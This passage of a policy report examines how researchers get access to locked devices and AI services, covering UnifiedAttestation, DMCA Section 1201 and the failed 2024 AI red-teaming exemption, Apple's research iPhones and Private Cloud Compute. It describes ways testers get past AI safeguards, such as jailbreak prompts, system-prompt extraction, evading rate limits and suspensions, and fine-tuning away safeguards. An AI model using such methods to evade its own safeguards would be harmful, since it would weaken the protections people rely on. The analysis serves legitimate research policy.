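- an open set of tests for certifying a system on a particular phone model

The companies plan to test and certify one another's products. Volla says developers of Scandinavian government apps are considering the scheme.

In replies collected in GrapheneOS's *Introducing*, the project rejects UnifiedAttestation. It says that the scheme only adds a central authority on top of Android's hardware attestation, which is already open to everyone, and that companies "should not be the ones deciding what's allowed" when their own products need certification. It calls the scheme an illegal cartel and threatens to sue once an app accepts the members' systems but refuses GrapheneOS. One user replied that the scheme competes with Google's and that anyone else could set up another.

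No court has ruled on the legal claim, and companies often write standards together lawfully. GrapheneOS's practical objection is stronger, because four companies that each need the other three to approve their phones have a reason to be lenient with one another and slow with outsiders. Volla's chief executive, Jörg Wurzer, argues that inspection by competitors increases trust, and competitors do have a reason to look for faults. An independent body could instead run the published tests and certify any system that passes, whether or not its maker is a member. The companies are discussing a move to the Eclipse Foundation, a large European open-source organisation, which might make this easier. GrapheneOS would rather have every service decide for itself. That avoids a central gatekeeper, but a small bank may never do the work of checking each system.

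GrapheneOS also depends on manufacturers that let owners install another system. Until recently, it officially supported only Google's Pixels. Slashdot's *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Its Android Partners Using Pixel Exclusives* (2026) dates the first reports of a partnership with an unnamed large phone maker to 2025. The partner was Motorola, which announced the Signature 27, a phone that will have a GrapheneOS version, in early November 2026. Even though it comes from a well-known manufacturer, the phone won't pass Play Integrity unless Google certifies its software, so banks will have to add new fingerprints.

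On 19 and 20 November GrapheneOS accused Google of trying to stop such partnerships. It alleged that Google asked phone makers whether they were working with the project and threatened them by citing the licence for Google's apps (Simons, 2026, *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it*). GrapheneOS also expects Google to lock Pixel bootloaders, and said it wanted to speak to the US attorney general. It blamed Google's business side but praised its engineers, who had added support for GrapheneOS's browser to Google's passkey software.

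These are one party's claims. TechSpot's *GrapheneOS accuses Google of pressuring phone makers to stay away* (2026) makes the same point, and Google and Motorola had not responded when Simons published. Google has lost court cases over agreements that restricted manufacturers from shipping altered versions of Android, which makes the accusation plausible but doesn't prove it. A letter from Google to a manufacturer would be much better evidence. The claim about Pixels is only a prediction. If it came true, new Pixels would resemble the ARM devices of 2012, and someone who couldn't install GrapheneOS wouldn't benefit from a bank accepting its key.

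### Several certifiers for AI researchers

The AI equivalent would be to let several bodies certify researchers, so that no AI company alone decides who qualifies. This is an inference from the history of PCs and phones, not a description of an existing programme. A university, a professional association or a public testing institute could examine a researcher's record and sign a credential. An AI company would publish a list of the certifiers it accepts and give the researchers they certify the same access as people it has reviewed itself.

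Each additional certifier reduces wrongful refusals but also gives dishonest applicants another chance to be approved. Suppose there are three certifiers, each wrongly refuses 20% of legitimate researchers and wrongly approves 1% of dishonest applicants, and their mistakes are independent. All three would refuse 0.2³, or 0.8%, of legitimate researchers, and at least one would approve 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of dishonest applicants. Real mistakes would overlap. A researcher who works under a pseudonym might fail all three reviews for the same reason, and a dishonest applicant would look for the most careless certifier. The AI company would therefore need the power to drop a certifier with a poor record, and it would need to publish the grounds for doing so. Otherwise, the company would again be deciding alone.

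Funding could be a bigger obstacle than technology. PCs could always have accepted a Linux signing authority, but nobody paid for one, and Microsoft remained the main signer. AI companies that fund certifiers may gain influence over them. Certifiers run by rival AI companies would have the same conflict of interest that GrapheneOS sees in UnifiedAttestation.

A credential for a person is also less reliable than a signature on a bootloader, because the signed file stays the same but a certified researcher can change employer, lend out an account or lose a password. An AI company would need to suspend a credential quickly when it sees signs of abuse. The certifier could then examine the evidence and restore access if the company was wrong. The mistaken block of August 2024 did limited damage because owners could undo it themselves. A researcher who uses a model on a company's servers could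 not undo a suspension and would have to wait for the certifier's decision.

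## Exempting research by law: copy protection and Section 1201

The exceptions in Secure Boot and on phones depend on a company agreeing to accept another key. A legislature can bypass the company by making it lawful for researchers to break the check. The United States has tried this under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that bans breaking digital locks but allows exemptions. The exemptions have worked fairly well for security researchers. AI researchers asked for one in 2024, and the government refused, mainly because Section 1201 was not what hindered their research.

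### What the law forbids

Section 1201 makes it illegal to get past a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Someone who writes a program to unscramble a DVD without a licence can break the law even if they only want a short clip of the film for a review. Using the clip may well be fair use, the American rule that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and research, but the law treats breaking the lock separately from copying. The ban also covers locks on the software in cars, insulin pumps and voting machines, because that software is copyrighted too.

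A copyright owner can claim up to $2,500 in damages for each act. Someone who breaks the law wilfully and for financial gain can go to prison for up to five years for a first offence.

A second ban forbids making, selling or giving away a product designed mainly to break such locks. The exemptions that officials grant every three years lift only the ban on breaking a lock, so a blind reader may be allowed to unlock an e-book even though nobody is clearly allowed to supply the program that does it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, says most people can't use one without outside help and warns that the lack of help could make exemptions "a de facto nullity" (NTIA, 2024). This affects security researchers less because many can write their own tools, but others may need the same code to repeat their work.

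Congress also wrote two permanent exemptions for researchers, both of which allow some tools:

- **Encryption research.** The researcher must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, need to break the encryption for the research, and have tried in good faith to get permission. A court also considers whether the person works, studies or has training in the field, and whether they told the copyright owner what they found.
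- **Security testing.** The tester must have authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer. A court considers whether the tester used the results only to improve security there, or shared them directly with the developer.

Researchers lose either exemption if they break another law in the process. These terms suit a consultant working for a client but are awkward for someone who studies a product to warn the public. The question about training also counts against self-taught researchers.

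Anyone else must rely on the three-yearly rulemaking:

1. Someone petitions for an exemption covering a class of works, such as the programs in cars.
2. Supporters must show that the ban will probably harm lawful uses during the next three years. The legal test, which U.S. Copyright Office (2024) restates, is "more likely than not". Opponents then file their objections.
3. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, consults NTIA and makes a recommendation.
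4. The Librarian of Congress adopts the exemptions, which expire after three years unless somebody asks to renew them.

The first rulemaking, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

### Early threats against researchers

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and electronics companies, offered a prize to anyone who could defeat its watermarks, hidden signals meant to control the copying of recordings. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues said they had defeated all the watermarks, and gave up the prize so that they could publish. In April 2001 a recording industry executive warned them by letter that publication could expose them to legal action under the DMCA, and they withdrew their paper from a conference. They then sued to establish their right to publish. The industry said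 it had no intention of suing them, and they presented the paper that August. A court later dismissed their case.

Alex Halderman, a Princeton student, showed in 2003 that holding down the Shift key could stop SunnComm's copy protection from installing itself on a Windows computer. SunnComm said it would sue him but dropped the plan within days. Two years later, Halderman and Felten found that copy protection on some Sony BMG music CDs left customers' computers open to attack. They consulted lawyers for several weeks before saying anything publicly, and another researcher published first.

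None of these threats led to a judgment against a researcher, so the harm the law did would not show up in a count of court cases. While Halderman and Felten took legal advice, people went on playing the CDs without knowing about the danger. In 2006 the Librarian exempted security research on CDs like Sony's, and in 2010 extended similar protection to research on video games.

### How the security-research exemption grew

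The Librarian adopted a broader exemption for good-faith security research in 2015 and has widened it twice since:

| Year | What researchers may examine | Main conditions added or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, and implantable medical devices not in use by patients | A controlled test environment, no breach of any other law, and a one-year wait for everything except voting machines |
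| 2018 | Any lawfully acquired device, and other computers with the owner's or operator's permission | The list of device types goes, and the test environment need no longer be "controlled" |
| 2021 | The same | Breaking another law no longer cancels the exemption |
| 2024 | The same | Renewed without change |

The exemption was delayed for a year because federal agencies responsible for vehicles and medical devices worried about safety. In July 2017, with the exemption in effect, the DEF CON hacking conference opened a room full of voting machines that attendees could take apart with less fear of a claim under Section 1201.

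In 2015 researchers persuaded the Register that access controls had held back legitimate security work. In 2018 they argued that the list of devices left out important equipment and that it was unclear what counted as a controlled environment. Before the 2021 change, according to NTIA, the Justice Department's computer crime section pointed out that a researcher who inadvertently broke an unrelated law could lose the exemption and face much heavier liability under Section 1201. The Register agreed. A researcher who breaks another law still faces the penalty for that offence, so manufacturers lost very little by the change.

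Researchers must still test in an environment designed to avoid harm, use what they learn primarily to improve security or safety, and avoid helping anyone infringe copyright. They must also have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. NTIA objected in 2021 that researchers sometimes can't tell what "lawfully acquired" means. For instance, someone may buy a used machine whose software licence forbids resale.

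The exemption does not depend on who the researcher is. A hobbyist with a second-hand router qualifies on the same terms as a professor, without having to prove their identity or join a programme.

### The constitutional challenge

In 2016 two people asked the courts to strike down the law instead of relying on exemptions. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to study the security of devices and publish a book about his methods. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, wanted to sell a device that would let people record and edit high-definition video. In *Green v. Department of Justice* they argued that Section 1201 restricted free speech, and that the rulemaking made people ask officials for permission to speak.

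In December 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to protect Huang from the law while the case continued. It accepted that computer code can be speech, but held that the law targets what the code does, which is open a lock, rather than any idea it expresses. The government conceded that Green's planned book would not break the law, so the court found he faced no threat that it could block. In August 2024 the same court rejected the challenge to the law as a whole, including the claim that the rulemaking amounts to censorship.

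The concession about Green's book should reassure academics who describe how to defeat a digital lock, though a court ruling would protect them better. Researchers who want to break locks still need an exemption or a change in the law.

### What AI researchers asked for in 2024

Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office in 2023 for an exemption that would let people get past the protections on generative AI models to study bias. Other supporters widened the request to cover "trustworthiness" research, meaning tests for discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output. These supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne, OpenPolicy, and researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford. They thought the existing exemption might protect someone who finds a security flaw in an AI system but not someone who shows that it discriminates against Black applicants.

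The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in favour of this kind of research. NTIA recommended an exemption and drafted wording that would have covered good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs in an AI system", provided that the researcher took care to avoid harm and used the results primarily to make the system more trustworthy.

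Film, music, news and games companies opposed the exemption, as did a group representing app developers and the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray copy protection. A lawyer for the entertainment companies said it could cover "any computer under the sun". The licensing bodies feared that it would let people break the protection on a Blu-ray player with an AI feature. These worries came partly from loose drafting, which the Register could have corrected. The opponents had a better objection, which was that supporters had not shown which digital locks they needed to break, and that the supporters' problems came from companies' terms of service.

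In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register first narrowed the request to generative AI that companies offer as an online service, because supporters' evidence was about services such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The supporters had not identified any research on open models that the law had impeded. According to one of their own papers, independent researchers concentrated on Meta's open models because they could download the weights and test the models without risking an account.

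She accepted that the research was valuable and that any copying covered by copyright law would probably be fair use. But she recommended refusing the exemption because supporters had not shown that Section 1201 caused their difficulties. Companies were suspending accounts, limiting requests and changing models without notice, and an exemption would not stop them. Section 1201 also probably did not cover the researchers' methods.

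### The evidence of deterred research

Two projects show how the harm researchers had suffered differed from what they needed to prove. In the first, a team testing jailbreaks on chatbots left Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. The team did not mention fear of a lawsuit, and it tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting such problems.

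In the second, the artist Reid Southen was investigating whether Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney banned him, and when he opened two more accounts to finish the work, it banned those too and kept his subscription fees. The Register found no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with Section 1201.

Supporters also relied on *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a paper by more than 20 researchers that lists Section 1201 among the legal risks of testing AI. The Register objected that the paper gave no example of a project dropped because of that section. NTIA was satisfied with less evidence, citing the academics' statements about their own experience and an open letter, signed by over 350 researchers, which said that account suspensions and legal threats discourage independent testing.

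NTIA has a point, because someone who drops a project on a lawyer's advice rarely publishes an account of it. But the Register wanted only a concrete example, not necessarily a lawsuit or a threatening letter. She doubted that a Section 1201 claim would succeed, so without an example she had no good reason to think the fear was justified. The Sony case could have met this standard, since it involved a known product, a known flaw and a delay of several weeks.

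She was also cautious because, if she granted an exemption for something already legal, people might infer that anyone outside the exemption was breaking the law.

### Which testing methods the law leaves alone

Supporters and NTIA had both asked for a clear statement of what Section 1201 covers, and the Register went through the methods one by one:

| Testing method | Register's view | NTIA's view |
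|---|---|---|
| Using a valid account in a way the terms of service forbid | Outside the ban | Agrees |
| Opening a new account after a suspension | Outside the ban | Agrees |
| Slowing down automated requests, or changing internet address, to avoid a rate limit | Probably outside | Agrees |
| Wording prompts to get past a model's safeguards | Probably outside | Sometimes covered |
| Further training that weakens a model's safeguards | Probably outside | No separate view |
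| Hacking the login system | May be covered | May be covered |

A login page is legally a lock because it requires a password or key. But a researcher who enters a valid password uses the lock as its maker intended, even if the company would have refused the account had it known about the research. Most trial courts that have considered the question agree. NTIA added that the opposite rule would turn ordinary disputes between websites and their users into possible crimes.

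Rate limits cap how often an account can send requests, so a user who reaches one has to wait but doesn't need a key. Supporters had described programs that pause for longer after each error as a way around these limits. The Register pointed out that OpenAI's own instructions explain how to write such a program.

The question was harder for safeguards, of which the Register considered three kinds: filters that check requests and answers, hidden instructions added to a user's prompt, and training that makes a model less likely to produce harmful text. None of them requires anything like a key, and "a near infinite variety of prompts" will pass the filters. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt like any other. The closest case to circumvention was a string of seemingly random text that makes a model ignore its training, and she doubted that even this would count.

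NTIA disagreed about jailbreaks that extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that many companies give a model and may train it not to reveal. The prompt could be a copyrighted work, so a researcher who extracts it might be getting past a measure that controls access to that work. This reading seems reasonable because NTIA identified both a protected text and a barrier around it. The Register replied only that jailbreaks as described in the evidence were unlikely to count as getting past such a measure. A researcher who extracts system prompts therefore has less protection from her decision than one who tests for racist answers.

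Researchers threatened by a company can cite these conclusions, but the Register qualified many of them with words such as "unlikely", and a court could disagree. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that a clarification is not an exemption. It warns that Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that is not about security, and that researchers may also face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

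### Why an exemption does not open an online model

According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgment on the research. The request was "not within the scope of 1201" because of where the model runs.

A researcher who studies a router has the device in hand, so once the law permits bypassing its copy protection, the manufacturer has no easy way to stop the work. An online model runs on the company's computers, so research on it depends on the company processing each request. If the Librarian had granted the exemption, it would have protected testers from claims under Section 1201, but it would not have restored a suspended account or made Anthropic switch off Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. For researchers to get that access, the company must grant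 it or a law must require the company to do so.

NTIA tried to make the exemption fit online services by removing the requirement that researchers own the device or have the operator's permission. The Register called this a dramatic expansion. The change would have applied mainly to other people's servers, which the researchers had no legal right to use, and she would have had to consider the cost of the computing power the researchers consumed. Even NTIA's wording left companies free to rely on other laws.

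NTIA also proposed interpreting the existing security-research exemption to cover some trustworthiness research, arguing that biased output can be a security flaw. The Register declined, partly because nobody had petitioned for that change. The change would have helped few of the supporters, because the existing exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or permission from the computer's operator.

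An exemption would be more useful for models inside devices. If a researcher buys a device that contains an encrypted model and breaks the encryption, Section 1201 could well apply, because the encryption actually controls access to the model and the researcher has the device. A researcher looking for security flaws can probably rely on the existing exemption, but one looking for bias is in a weaker position. Courts have yet to settle whether copyright protects a model's weights at all. A petition about such devices would fit the law much better than the 2024 petition, whose supporters gave no examples of research on them. Even with an exemption, researchers would still have to extract the model from hardware designed to prevent it.

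### The failed promise at the W3C

A standards body can protect researchers without waiting for a government, if its members agree. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) had a chance to do so with Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard way for web pages to play copy-protected video through a browser component. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had joined the W3C, feared that the standard would expose browser security researchers to claims under Section 1201.

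In 2016 EFF proposed that members working on the standard promise not to use such laws against security researchers, people who adapt video for disabled viewers, or makers of compatible products. Members would still have been able to sue anyone who broke another law, for example by infringing copyright. The W3C already had a similar arrangement for patents, under which members working on a standard agree to license for free the patents it needs.

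The W3C went ahead without the promise. Its director, Tim Berners-Lee, argued that film companies would use copy protection anyway, and that users were safer with it inside a browser than in a separate program. This is a fair argument for a standard, but not for letting the companies behind it keep the right to sue researchers. In September 2017, after EFF appealed, 58.4% of the members who voted supported publication, 30.8% opposed it and the rest abstained. EFF resigned from the W3C.

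The promise would have suited browser researchers, because they have the component on their own computers and mainly need protection from lawsuits. It would have bound only the companies that made it, so a film studio outside the W3C could still have sued. The proposal had its best chance before publication, while the companies still wanted the W3C's approval. An organisation that wants a similar promise from AI companies should ask while it has something to withhold, such as a certification or a contract.

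### The rulemaking now under way

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Register intends to recommend renewing all of them except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents challenged and which will now go through the full process. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research, so that exemption's current terms will probably continue.

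The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions, together with the disputed medical one, into ten classes. Its overview page names only the class on repair, but AI researchers can check the notice of 28 October 2026 to see whether another class covers their work. Supporters must file evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March.

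If a class covers AI research, supporters have up to 25 pages to provide the evidence that was missing in 2024. They would do best to describe a particular device, the lock on its model, and a study that someone delayed or abandoned because of Section 1201. More reports of suspended chatbot users would probably fail again.

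## Supplying research devices and inspectable copies

A legal exemption protects researchers who break a product's lock, but it doesn't save them the work of breaking it. A manufacturer can do that by supplying a version researchers may open while keeping the product it sells locked. Apple does this with iPhones, which it lends to researchers it selects, and with its AI server software, which anyone with a suitable Mac can run.

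### Apple's research phones

The Security Research Device is an iPhone that Apple builds with its usual restrictions relaxed. Apple says on its programme page that researchers can open a command line, run any tool, give programs permissions that Apple normally controls, and alter the kernel. On an ordinary iPhone, a researcher has to exploit a flaw to get this access. Researchers who report the flaw lose that access once Apple fixes it, so they have a reason to keep it secret. The research device removes this reason because access to it doesn't depend on a flaw.

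The conditions are fairly strict:

- Applicants need a record of finding security flaws, on Apple's systems or other modern ones. They must be adults, live in an eligible country, and not have worked for Apple in the past 12 months.
- The phone remains Apple's property, on a renewable 12-month loan. It must stay on the participant's premises, and only people Apple has authorised may use it.
- Research may cover any part of the iPhone or its operating system except Apple Pay and other companies' apps.
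- Participants must promptly report any vulnerability that they use the phone to find, test or confirm.

These terms rule out tinkerers, who want to change the phone they carry. They also rule out someone auditing a bank's app or an AI company's app, even though both run on iPhones. The programme is meant to help new researchers get started on iPhones, but it requires them to have already built a research record somewhere. Apple partly addressed this when it opened applications for 2024 by offering phones to selected university teachers, who could ask for several students to use one.

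The programme's terms also require researchers to report flaws that they find by other means and then use the phone to confirm. When the programme began in 2020, critics objected mainly to Apple's control over publication. Afifi-Sabet, in *Apple’s new iPhone bug-hunting scheme branded a “poison pill”*, reported that Apple would usually give researchers a publication date and promised to work in good faith to fix each flaw as soon as practical. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, instead gives companies a 90-day deadline, which puts pressure on them to repair the flaw. The current programme page keeps the duty to report but does not mention a publication date. The loan terms have changed little since MacRumors' *Apple Launches Security Research Device Program* (2020) described a renewable 12-month loan.

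Apple said in 2023 that participants had found 130 serious vulnerabilities since it announced the programme in 2019. This suggests the phones are useful, but the programme page doesn't give the number of participants, and experienced researchers would have found some of the flaws anyway. Comparing participants with applicants Apple turned down would be more informative.

Participants can publish unflattering results. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) used a research phone for part of *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, which found several differences between Apple's documents and its running service. They reported the vulnerabilities to Apple before publishing.

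### Corellium's virtual iPhones

Corellium, an American company, sells software that simulates an iPhone, so researchers can examine its operating system, iOS, without a phone from Apple. EFF points out that they also don't need Apple's permission and can inspect the system in ways a real iPhone prevents. Customers therefore don't have to apply for Apple's research phone or accept the duty to report that comes with it. However, a simulation can't show how a phone's physical parts behave, and someone has to pay for the software.

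Apple sued Corellium for copyright infringement in 2019. In December 2020 a federal court in Florida ruled that Corellium's use of Apple's code was fair, but left a claim under the DMCA for trial. According to Law Street Media's *Apple Files Appeal After Partly Settling Corellium Copyright Dispute*, the companies settled in August 2021 before the trial, and Apple appealed the fair-use ruling.

In May 2023, the appeals court upheld the main ruling, agreeing that copying iOS for security research was fair use. It sent back to the lower court the questions about Corellium's responsibility for infringement by others and about Apple's icons (*Apple v. Corellium out*, 2023). Apple asked for a rehearing, which the court refused in August without any judge asking for a vote (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2023). That December, the companies settled everything that remained on undisclosed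 terms, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple and Corellium settle four-year court battle* (2023).

The settlement left the fair-use ruling in place, so other makers of research copies can cite it. But no court decided the DMCA claim, so a company that sells a similar tool could still be sued under the law's separate ban on products for breaking digital locks. It would also need enough money for four years of litigation.

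### Developer modes

Some manufacturers let owners unlock devices they already have. A Chromebook's developer mode turns off the check on the operating system and gives the owner full control of it. Turning on developer mode erases the machine's data, and a warning then appears at every start. Xbox One and later consoles also have a developer mode, which Microsoft opened to the public in 2016. It runs programs the owner has written or collected, but only inside a restricted area, so it gives far less control than a Chromebook's.

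| | Who can use it | What it opens | What the manufacturer withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's research phone | Researchers Apple selects | Nearly the whole system, including the kernel | Research on Apple Pay and other companies' apps |
| Chromebook developer mode | Any owner, unless a school or employer manages the machine | The whole operating system | Services that require proof of the normal state, such as some protected video |
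| Xbox developer mode | Any owner who registers a developer account | A restricted area for the owner's programs | Games sold to the public, until the owner switches back |

A developer mode, like owner-enrolled keys on PCs, doesn't require anyone to judge the owner's reasons. It also protects other companies, because a film service can refuse a Chromebook in developer mode and the owner can still use the machine for other things. This works well for someone who wants to write software or learn how the system works, but it is of little use to a researcher who wants to study a service that refuses such devices.

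Apple withholds less control from Mac owners, who can turn off the protections that stop programs from altering the system. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's AI servers still answered requests from a Mac with these protections off. The researchers could therefore send their own questions to a model that Apple offers only through features such as email summaries. They could also copy the tokens that limit each device's use, and got six from a single Mac before Apple stopped issuing more. If Apple had refused requests from such Macs, it would have prevented the copying, and probably the independent test of its model too.

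### Whether an outlet for hobbyists reduces attacks

Console designers and hackers have both argued that a developer mode makes the locked mode safer. They reason that hobbyists who can run their own programs have no reason to attack the locked mode, so pirates lose the help of skilled people who never wanted to copy games.

The usual example is the PlayStation 3, which Sony sold from 2006 with a feature for installing Linux. Sony removed the feature with an update in April 2010. That December, the group fail0verflow showed how to calculate Sony's secret signing key, and argued that the console had gone so long without being hacked because hobbyists had been able to use Linux on it.

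The evidence that removing the Linux feature led to the break is weaker than the timing suggests. The hacker George Hotz had already announced a successful attack in January 2010, when many owners still had the feature, and he used Linux to carry it out. Sony then cited security as its reason for removing the feature. The group could calculate the key because Sony had reused a number that should have been random for each signature. That mistake would have exposed the key to anyone who examined the signatures, although the removal may have prompted more people to do so.

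Nobody published a way to run copied games on the Xbox One during its first ten years, so it is sometimes cited as the opposite case. Good security explains this record at least as well as the console's developer mode does, because the console also resisted attack between its release in 2013 and the introduction of a public developer mode in 2016.

Comparing a few consoles with very different defences can't settle whether a developer mode reduces attacks. It could plausibly reduce attacks by hobbyists, who say they want to run their own software, but not by pirates and cheats, who want what the mode withholds. A manufacturer considering such a mode should justify it by the legitimate work it allows and treat any fall in attacks as a bonus.

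### Private Cloud Compute, step by step

Attestation lets outsiders check the vendor in Private Cloud Compute, the system Apple uses for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Ordinary end-to-end encryption would not hide these requests from Apple, because Apple's server is the recipient and has to read a request to answer it. Apple promises that the server uses the request only to produce an answer, deletes it afterwards, and never lets Apple's staff see it.

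Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a user's device and outside researchers can check part of that promise:

1. Apple records the measurements of each software release in a public log. The log is append-only, meaning that Apple can add entries but can't remove one without others being able to detect it.
2. Each server starts through Secure Boot and runs only code that Apple has signed. Protected hardware in the server holds the keys for reading requests, and the server produces signed evidence of its software.
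3. The user's device checks the evidence from several servers and compares it with the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a listed release can read it, and sends nothing to the others.
4. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant updates come out if that is sooner.
5. A researcher downloads the software, checks that it matches the log, and looks for anything that breaks Apple's promises.

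Apple's server has to pass a check run by the customer's phone, the reverse of a bank checking the phone. Anyone can read the log without identifying themselves.

The log also helps protect users who never read it. If Apple wanted to run special software to spy on one person, that person's phone would reject the server unless Apple listed the software publicly, where researchers could later find it. Apple makes such targeting harder by sending requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. But under the 90-day allowance, phones may trust a release for weeks before any outsider can examine it, so the log would preserve evidence of a bad release but not prevent its use in the meantime.

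For the fifth step, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduces the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software on a Mac with an Apple processor and at least 16 GB of memory. To run the software there, Apple made small changes to the start-up process and kernel but left the programs above them unchanged. Researchers can pause and alter the software and send requests to demonstration models. Apple has also published the source code of some important components and pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

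Dittmar and colleagues note that security researchers outside universities have repurposed the environment as a virtual iPhone, so Apple now gives away software that can do something close to what it sued Corellium over.

### What outsiders have found

A researcher has already found a serious flaw using the research environment. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* described a weakness in the program that sets up a new server. An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could have written files with full privileges and sent some of the server's operating records to an outside machine. A function that should have checked the configuration was empty in the published source code. Apple paid the researcher $150,000.

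This is good evidence that the exception works, because someone outside Apple found a flaw in the server software without attacking a server in use. Attestation would not have caught the flaw, since the faulty program was part of the approved software.

Apple's servers use anonymous tokens to check that a request comes from a permitted device without learning whose it is. According to Apple's documents, a server confirms that each single-use token came from the longer-lived token on the same device. When Dittmar and colleagues tested the live service, however, it kept working after they replaced one Mac's tokens with another's. They could also use a supposedly single-use token between two and five times.

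The published source code contains a check of the longer-lived token's signature, but the servers accepted tokens with the signature blanked out. A researcher who only read the code would have concluded that the check was running. These faults mainly weaken Apple's protection against overuse and do not expose anyone's requests, but they show why outsiders need to test the service as well as read its code. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documents without changing the checks.

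The study also finds that researchers can't rebuild Apple's programs from the published source code and get identical files, partly because Apple has released only some of the source. They can confirm that a server runs a particular compiled program, but to learn what it does they have to analyse the compiled version, which is slower and needs more skill than reading source code.

Researchers can't check how Apple prepares and protects the physical servers, but an outside auditor does. Apple publishes the audit reports every quarter, and each covers the previous 12 months. The auditor expressly gives no assurance about Apple's AI services.

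### What the log leaves hidden

A phone that uses the log accepts a server under a simple rule. If *B* is the server's program, *m*(*B*) its measurement and *L* the set of measurements in the log, the phone accepts *B* when

the attestation of *m*(*B*) is valid, and *m*(*B*) ∈ *L*.

The rule doesn't describe what *B* does with the user's data. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small experiment to show the consequences. They focused on Apple Reference Image, which certifies that a photo came from an iPhone's camera and must send the raw picture to Private Cloud Compute for processing.

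Husain and Nguyen wrote two server programs that processed photos in the same way, but one also kept a gradient, the set of numbers a model would use to learn from the photo. They signed both programs and put both in their own log. Across 27 photos, both programs passed every check and returned identical files. The researchers could use the gradient, which took up about 48 kilobytes, to rebuild the small version of the photo it was computed from, almost without error.

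The experiment establishes that users depend on somebody inspecting the listed software, because their phones can't inspect it. It did not use Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple trains on anyone's photos. They also approved the dishonest program themselves, so the result was built into the design. Apple would have to list and publish such a program, and a researcher who took it apart might find the code that kept the gradient. Apple's servers also discard their storage keys at every restart and let only predefined records leave, although Sentry's flaw showed that someone could get around the limits on records.

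Researchers can learn even less about the model from the log. A measurement can show that the model's file has not changed, but not what data Apple trained the model on, how accurate it is, or whether it treats people fairly. Researchers can't settle these questions about the model that customers use by testing the research environment's demonstration models, and Apple offers no public interface for sending the customer model arbitrary prompts.

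Dittmar and colleagues got around this with their opened Macs. Apple blocked a token after about 1,000 requests in a day, so they collected tokens from several devices to run tests with thousands of questions. With the prompting method Apple had used in 2024, the model scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported, although the researchers couldn't be sure that their settings matched Apple's. They also tested for racial bias by giving the model identical job applications under different names. The model declined to choose, and when they forced it to, it always picked the first application. Supporters of the 2024 copyright exemption wanted to protect this kind of research, which in this case depended on Apple continuing to serve altered computers.

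Apple's newest servers will make inspection more complicated. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (Apple's research blog, 8 June 2026), Apple said it would run some requests on Google's cloud, using processors from Intel and Nvidia. Apple keeps sole control over which software its devices trust and promises to publish all the compiled programs. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent companies, so one dishonest supplier should not be able to fake it alone.

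Researchers are due to get access to live servers in a special research mode through Apple's bounty programme. That would help with faults like the inactive signature check, but if Apple chooses who gets access, it will again be selecting researchers, which the Mac environment avoided. According to InfoQ (2026), the new servers began as a preview alongside Apple's own. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer and publish details of the research programme later in the year.

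### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar system in November 2025, but outsiders could verify much less of it. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the company published digests (fingerprints calculated from the files) of its server programs. Someone can use a digest to detect that a program has changed, but not to read the program. Google said a later release would let experts inspect the attestation evidence.

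Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the first release. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) summarise the review in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on it and saw source code that Google had not published. They found, among other things, that an attacker might in some conditions identify users from the timing of their requests, though they considered this hard to exploit. The review did not cover the phone apps or the underlying platform for protected computing on ordinary processors.

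Anderson and colleagues also explain that a user's phone trusts a key stored on Google's systems. Google's central control system checks a server's attestation and authorises it to use that key, so the phone relies on Google to have checked its own server properly. They conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but not if Google "as a whole organization" decides to take their data. They considered this unavoidable, because any company that designs the hardware could build in a way to extract the data. Apple could do this with its own servers too, but a public copy of the software at least makes it harder to extract data through software without anyone noticing.

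| | Apple | Google at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | Measurements of every release | Digests of server programs |
| Server software | Published for anyone to inspect | Available to auditors |
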